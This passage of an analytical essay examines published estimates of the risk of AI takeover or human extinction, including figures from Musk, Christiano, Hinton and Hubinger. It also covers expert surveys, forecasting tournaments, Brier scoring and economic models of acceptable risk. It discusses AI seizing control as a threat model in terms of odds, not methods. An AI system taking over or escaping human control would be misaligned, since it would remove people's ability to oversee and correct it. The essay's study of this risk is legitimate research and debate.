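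A week later, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him to put a number on the near future. Christiano said the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly worse than 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Assuming that only a superintelligence could take over, the two full-speed figures imply that it would do so more than 30% of the time:

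P(takeover, if superintelligence arrives) > 0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.30.

Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists among Christiano's reasons the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He had therefore changed his estimate in response to events that other people can look up, while Musk's range barely moved between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

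Musk and Christiano may be closer on how likely an AI takeover is than on how bad it would be. Musk also expects humans to lose control within about a decade, but he counts that as a good outcome if the AI is kind. Christiano's 50% estimate therefore does not make him two and a half times as pessimistic as Musk.

### Converting the figures to an annual rate

A 20% risk over five years is much more urgent than a 20% risk over a century. One way to show the difference is to ask what constant yearly risk would add up to the total. If the yearly risk is *h*, humanity gets through each year with probability 1 − *h*, and through *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. Setting that equal to 1 − *P*, where *P* is the total risk, gives

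h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

| Estimate | Total risk | Years | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's 20%, if it covers five years | 20% | 5 | 4.4% |
| Musk's 20%, if it covers ten years | 20% | 10 | 2.2% |
| Musk's 20%, if it covers thirty years | 20% | 30 | 0.74% |
| Musk's 20%, if it covers a century | 20% | 100 | 0.22% |
| Hubinger's minimum | 10% | 10 | 1.0% |
| Low end of Hinton's range, over thirty years | 10% | 30 | 0.35% |
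| Christiano's coin flip | 50% | 3 | 21% |

A 20% chance can mean an annual risk four times Hubinger's minimum or less than a quarter of it, depending on the time horizon. If Musk meant 20% and not 10%, the five to ten years he gave Cruz would imply an annual risk of 2.2–4.4%, at the high end of that range.

The conversion also shows a change in Hinton's position that isn't visible in his headline number. The commentator Andrew Doyle gives Hinton's earlier estimate as 10–20% within thirty years. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, an undated session report, gives it as 20% within twenty years, for catastrophic harm. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed a reasonable enough guess, though nobody knew how to make a proper one. He said he had once thought such a disaster was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or even fewer. If his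 10% used to cover thirty years and now covers ten, the annual rate has tripled from 0.35% to 1.0%.

A constant rate is only an illustration, since hardly anyone in this debate thinks the danger is spread evenly over the years. Christiano wrote in 2023 that almost all of his takeover risk fell within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, so the yearly figure would be low at first, climb steeply and then drop. The formula also can't convert between estimates of different events. Hubinger's 1.0% is a yearly chance that everyone dies, while Christiano's 21% is a yearly chance that humans lose control.

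### Surveys and forecasting panels

Estimates from named individuals give a poor idea of what the field as a whole thinks. The best-known attempt to find out is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016. The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years at a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

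Musk's 20% is four times the survey's median of 5%, but less than one and a half times its mean. A minority of very worried researchers pulled the mean up to nearly three times the median. The survey question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so the median for extinction alone is very unlikely to have been higher than 5%.

These answers are three years old and predate most of the progress that alarmed Christiano. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon" in its *FAQ* in October 2025. More recent surveys have covered other people or other events.

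In February 2026 the organizers of a summit on existential risk polled attendees on the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Musk's 20% is below both the median and the mean, but people go to such a summit because they already think the risk is serious. Their answers also cover more than extinction. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

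Scribner reproduces results from a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. For 2025 to 2030, under business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%, and from cyberattacks and weapons at 21%. These figures are close to Musk's 20% but have little bearing on it, because an enormous catastrophe could still leave nearly everyone alive.

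Panels of trained forecasters have given much lower estimates of extinction risk. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Musk's 20% is more than fifty times the superforecaster median. The two groups' estimates barely converged over months of debate.

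There are good reasons not to treat the superforecasters' estimate as decisive. They made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed, and they gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI developments that later happened, while the specialists gave 24.6%. People who expect slow progress will naturally see less danger this century. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions, across all subjects, that had been resolved by mid-2025, which gives little reason to trust the specialists more.

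The institute's newer panel reverses the order on a smaller event, with superforecasters giving a higher probability than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven incident will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Most superforecasters evidently expect serious accidents or attacks involving AI, but an incident can meet that threshold and still be far smaller than human extinction.

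### Why the named figures are not a sample

Musk's 20% looks moderate in a list of famous people's estimates. But the names on such a list aren't a random sample of experts, so the middle estimate isn't a reliable measure of expert opinion. People get onto the list by being well known, being willing to state a number in public and, usually, stating one that a journalist finds worth printing. The list leaves out researchers who, for example, think the risk is 3% but say so only in private.

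People who think AI might kill everyone are also more likely to spend their careers trying to prevent it, and reporters then ask them for estimates. Adding more alignment researchers to the list would raise its average, and adding more venture capitalists would probably lower it, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

Many of the people on the list also know each other and have worked out their views together. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) mentions that Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential safety paper in 2016. They wrote another with Irving in 2018. Such ties don't guarantee agreement. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, yet LeCun's figure is about two thousand times smaller than Bengio's. Still, alarm shared by three former co-authors is weaker evidence than three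 strangers reaching the same view separately.

Two people's estimates can also draw on the same arguments because one has read the other's work. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, describes deciding to think properly about the risk and reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day. He admits that he found it hard to separate his own thoughts from what he had read. If he later arrived at a number, anyone who counted it alongside Yudkowsky's would be counting some of the same arguments twice.

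Statisticians have a simple formula for how much this costs. Suppose *n* estimates are equally reliable and their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Their average is then only as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ten people and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.8. Nobody has measured the correlation among p(doom) figures, and 0.5 is just an example, but even a moderate amount of shared thinking turns ten opinions into about two.

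Musk has credited his range to Hinton, whose own range is a compromise. In June 2024 Hinton explained that his own judgement put the risk above 50%, and that he lowered his estimate to 10–20% to allow for the views of people who disagreed with him. Averaging the estimates of Hinton, Musk and the sceptics therefore counts sceptical opinion up to three times, once directly, once through Hinton's estimate and once through Musk's.

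## Whether the 20% can be tested and what it would justify

Comparing Musk's 20% with other people's figures shows how unusual it is, but not whether it is right. Forecasters are normally judged on calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 20 of the 100 days to which they gave a 20% chance of rain. Human extinction can't be checked this way because it can happen only once and would leave nobody to do the checking. Musk also gave Rogan no deadline, so he can't be proved wrong by humanity surviving to any particular date.

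### What survival would show

Even a deadline would help less than one might expect. Suppose Musk had given a 20% chance of annihilation by the end of 2035, and someone else had given 1%. A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If humanity is still here in 2036, the two scores are

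(0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 and (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001.

The 1% forecast wins by a factor of 400. But survival was likely on either view, with a probability of 80% on Musk's and 99% on the other. Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible beforehand should now favour the 1% forecast by only 55 to 45:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55.

It would take about fourteen such survivals, each independent of the rest, to move the odds to 20 to 1. Humanity gets one.

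Scoring only the survivors also spoils the incentive to be honest. If the true chance of extinction is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. But the term p(1 − q)² covers the case in which everyone dies, and nobody will ever award that score. Only (1 − p)q² remains, and the way to minimize it is to say zero, however great the danger. Marc Andreessen's 0% will have a perfect score for as long as there is anyone to keep score.

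### Musk's dates for smarter-than-human AI

Musk made other forecasts to Rogan that people can check. Musk Wiki quotes him as expecting AI to surpass the smartest person "by maybe next year or a couple years". He thought it would probably surpass all humans combined in about 2029 or 2030. He has made versions of both predictions since at least 2024.

| Date | Occasion | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans combined |
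|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Interview with Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund | "Probably around the end of next year" (2025) | Within five years (by 2029) |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | 2026, or "a couple years" | 2029 or 2030 |
| January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Possibly "this year" (2026) | Possibly within five years (by early 2031) |
| July 2026 | *The Economist* interview | No date reported | In around five years (2031) |

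The date he gave Tangen, which Fortune (2024) reported, has passed. Musk evidently did not think the prediction had come true, because in January 2026 he said that AI could be smarter than any individual human that year, according to Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans*. His date for all humans combined has moved from 2029 to about 2031, although some of the change may be due to loose wording. A delay of this size is normal for him. Fortune noted that he once expected SpaceX to fly to Mars by 2024 and that Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years late.

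The deadline Musk gave Rogan has not passed, since "a couple years" from February 2025 extends into 2027. Whether the forecast has already come true depends on what "smarter" means.

If being smarter than the smartest human means doing well in hard contests, AI already ranks with the best young mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. But school students win gold there every year, so that result alone does not put AI ahead of the smartest human.

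Musk has also used "smarter" to mean breadth. Fortune (2025) reports that at the Grok 4 launch he called the model smarter than almost all graduate students "in all disciplines simultaneously". No human meets that standard, because nobody has studied every discipline.

Exam results can also be a poor guide to general ability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss a forecasting question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with this estimate but think it means little for policy, because exam results do not even show whether AI will replace workers.

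By the stricter standard of superintelligence, the forecast had not come true by December 2026. Musk set a similar standard for his later date when he told *The Economist* that AI would outdo people at everything except possibly "being human". Bersin objects in *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years* that being human is what intelligence is all about. By that definition, no AI could ever fulfil the forecast for either date.

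Musk's prediction for the end of 2025 was apparently too early, but he was right to expect fast progress when many careful forecasters did not. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and specialists had given it 8.6%.

None of this makes Musk much more credible on extinction, because his predicted dates concern only whether and when someone builds superintelligence, not whether it would then kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The test was weak because the groups in its tournament barely differed in accuracy, but it gives no reason to think that someone who predicts dates well also estimates the odds of extinction well.

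### The case against using such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for a figure like Musk's 20%. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. No past events are similar enough to the arrival of superintelligence to form a reference class for it. Two of the candidates, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people could control superintelligence.

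Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen a catastrophic impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones and using physics to work out how large an impact would be disastrous. The risk from AI depends on technology and politics, and no accepted theory turns those into probabilities. The estimate could otherwise be judged by the forecaster's track record, but nobody has a record of predicting anything like extinction. Extrapolating from the deaths that AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low risk, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, but that trend would describe current AI, not the future systems that people fear.

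Musk's figure is an easy target for this critique, since he has not derived it from anything and has repeatedly credited it to Hinton. It is also a number that someone could reach while knowing almost nothing. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper by two economists that they revised in April 2026, break the risk into four steps. AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁), it takes over the main decisions (*p*₂), and either its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃) or they go wrong later and it cannot correct them (*p*₄). The total is

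P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone with no idea how likely each step is might put every one at 50%, which gives 19%. To illustrate Musk's range, the economists suggest 100%, 80%, 10% and 10%, which gives 15%, though they stress that these figures are not his views. Someone who is guessing can therefore reach a similar total to someone who expects an AI takeover but trusts the AI.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes a blunter version of the argument in response to Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10%. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining many baseless numbers only produces a single baseless number. Shendruk also complains that talk of extinction benefits the industry and distracts from present harms, such as deepfake scams. Even if both complaints are true, the warnings could still be correct. The article also unintentionally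 shows how easily the terms of an estimate get lost. It changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030" and lists Musk at 10–30%, not his usual 10–20%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who exaggerate very rare risks can't be identified from their track records. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart. This part of their case applies less well to Musk, because 20% is not a tiny probability. A few dozen comparable events would be enough to distinguish it from 1%, but there are no comparable events.

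### The case for rough odds

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the blog that carried the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Englander thought policies should also work if the danger turns out to be high.

A government can refuse to name a probability, but it still has to act as if the risk were above or below some level. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would remove a fraction *r* of the risk *p* of losing something worth *L*. It is worth the money if

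p > C ÷ (r × L).

If a precaution costs 1% of what is at stake and would halve the risk, it is worth taking when the risk is above 2%. Anyone who rejects it as too expensive implicitly assumes that the risk is below that threshold. The government needs some idea of whether the risk is nearer 20% or 0.2%, but it doesn't need to know whether Musk should have said 10% or 20%, because both are well above the threshold.

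Another reader of the essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much difference a policy would make, which is *r* in the formula. A p(doom) such as Musk's 20% doesn't measure this, and a precaution that removes almost none of a large risk is a waste of money.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government could not justify a costly law by citing Musk's number. They favour policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. But they reject stronger measures because of a political judgement that people who want restrictions must prove their case, not because of evidence that the risk is low. They do not object to companies using such forecasts in their own decisions, so even on their view, it is reasonable to ask Musk, who runs an AI company, what his estimate implies.

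### Whether the gamble would be worth it

Musk answered in 2024 that the good scenario outweighs the bad one. The Stanford economist Charles Jones examined when that would be true in *The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024.

In Jones's simplest model, people use a powerful AI for *T* years. Consumption grows at a rate *g*, and each year there is a chance *δ* that the AI kills everyone. By the end, consumption per person is e^(gT) times as high, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the extra growth exceeds the expected loss of life:

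g > δ × v, or v < g ÷ δ.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, so *v* starts at roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and need extra money less. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and *v* equals 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. For illustration, Jones assumes 10% growth (*g*) and a 1% yearly extinction risk (*δ*). People should then use the AI until *v* reaches *g* ÷ *δ*, or 10, when consumption is about 55 times today's. That takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, so a 20% risk is acceptable on these assumptions. But if the yearly risk is 2%, *g* ÷ *δ*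 is only 5. Because *v* starts at 6, people should never switch the AI on.

If *γ* is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57%. People should then stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

The acceptable risk falls so far because well-being now has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, where death counts as 0, an average American life today scores 6 and a life of infinite wealth scores 7. A single gamble on infinite wealth is worth taking only if (1 − *δ*) × 7 is more than 6, so *δ* must be below about 14%, and a 20% risk is too high. Jones's fuller model includes the 2% growth that people would enjoy without AI, which halves the limit to about 7%.

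The fuller model gives these limits for a risk that people take once, at the start:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the answer because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate in Jones's model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which would make a 20% risk acceptable at every level of risk aversion in the table. Musk could use this argument. He expects people to live longer and, according to Fortune (2026), told an interviewer that the solution to longevity "will seem obvious" in retrospect. But he would have to show that AI could double lifespans and that people could not get the same benefit more safely.

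Every limit in the table is either above 20% or below 10%, so both ends of Musk's range lead to the same conclusion in each case. A 1% risk would be acceptable in every case. But Jones compares using AI with never using it, and waiting until it is safer might be better than either. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the limits.

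Growiec and Prettner would accept much less risk. In their model, explosive growth comes only after AI takes over the main decisions, much as Musk expects, and extinction can follow immediately or decades later. With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and risk aversion of 1.5, they would accept an immediate extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. With risk aversion of 1, the limit rises to 45%.

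The 0.28% depends heavily on how they value life. Their results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the subsistence level, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. That makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6, and leaves people with almost nothing to gain from getting richer. Jones's limits of 2–7% for ordinary risk aversion and no gain in lifespan are more believable, but 20% is still far above them.

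Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people should pay to remove the danger if nobody can stop AI, which Musk says is the case. For a 10% risk of immediate extinction and a further 10% risk of extinction 50 years later, close to their illustration of his views, they find that people should give up 94% of consumption every year, even with risk aversion of 1. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30% a year would make up the loss in about nine years, but it is still far more than anyone spends on AI safety.

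### Risks accepted and risks imposed

Both models assume a single planner who weighs everyone's interests. Growiec and Prettner expect that in practice a few political leaders and heads of AI labs will decide, people whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for existential risk and who may feel that competition leaves them no choice. Jones's model implies that the rich should be more cautious than the poor because they gain less from extra consumption, so Musk should be among the most cautious.

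Musk's rocket would endanger only people who chose to board it, whereas a 20% chance of annihilation endangers about eight billion people. That is 1.6 billion expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. Most of those eight billion have not agreed to the risk, and many would refuse it even if they accepted Musk's odds, because they care less about abundance or more about their children.

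Societies impose some risks without asking each person, as when they allow a power station near a town, but they do so at far lower odds and under laws that residents can challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The belief that abundance is worth a one-in-five chance of extinction is also controversial, and a lab that acts on it could do people much more harm than a limit on their freedom would.
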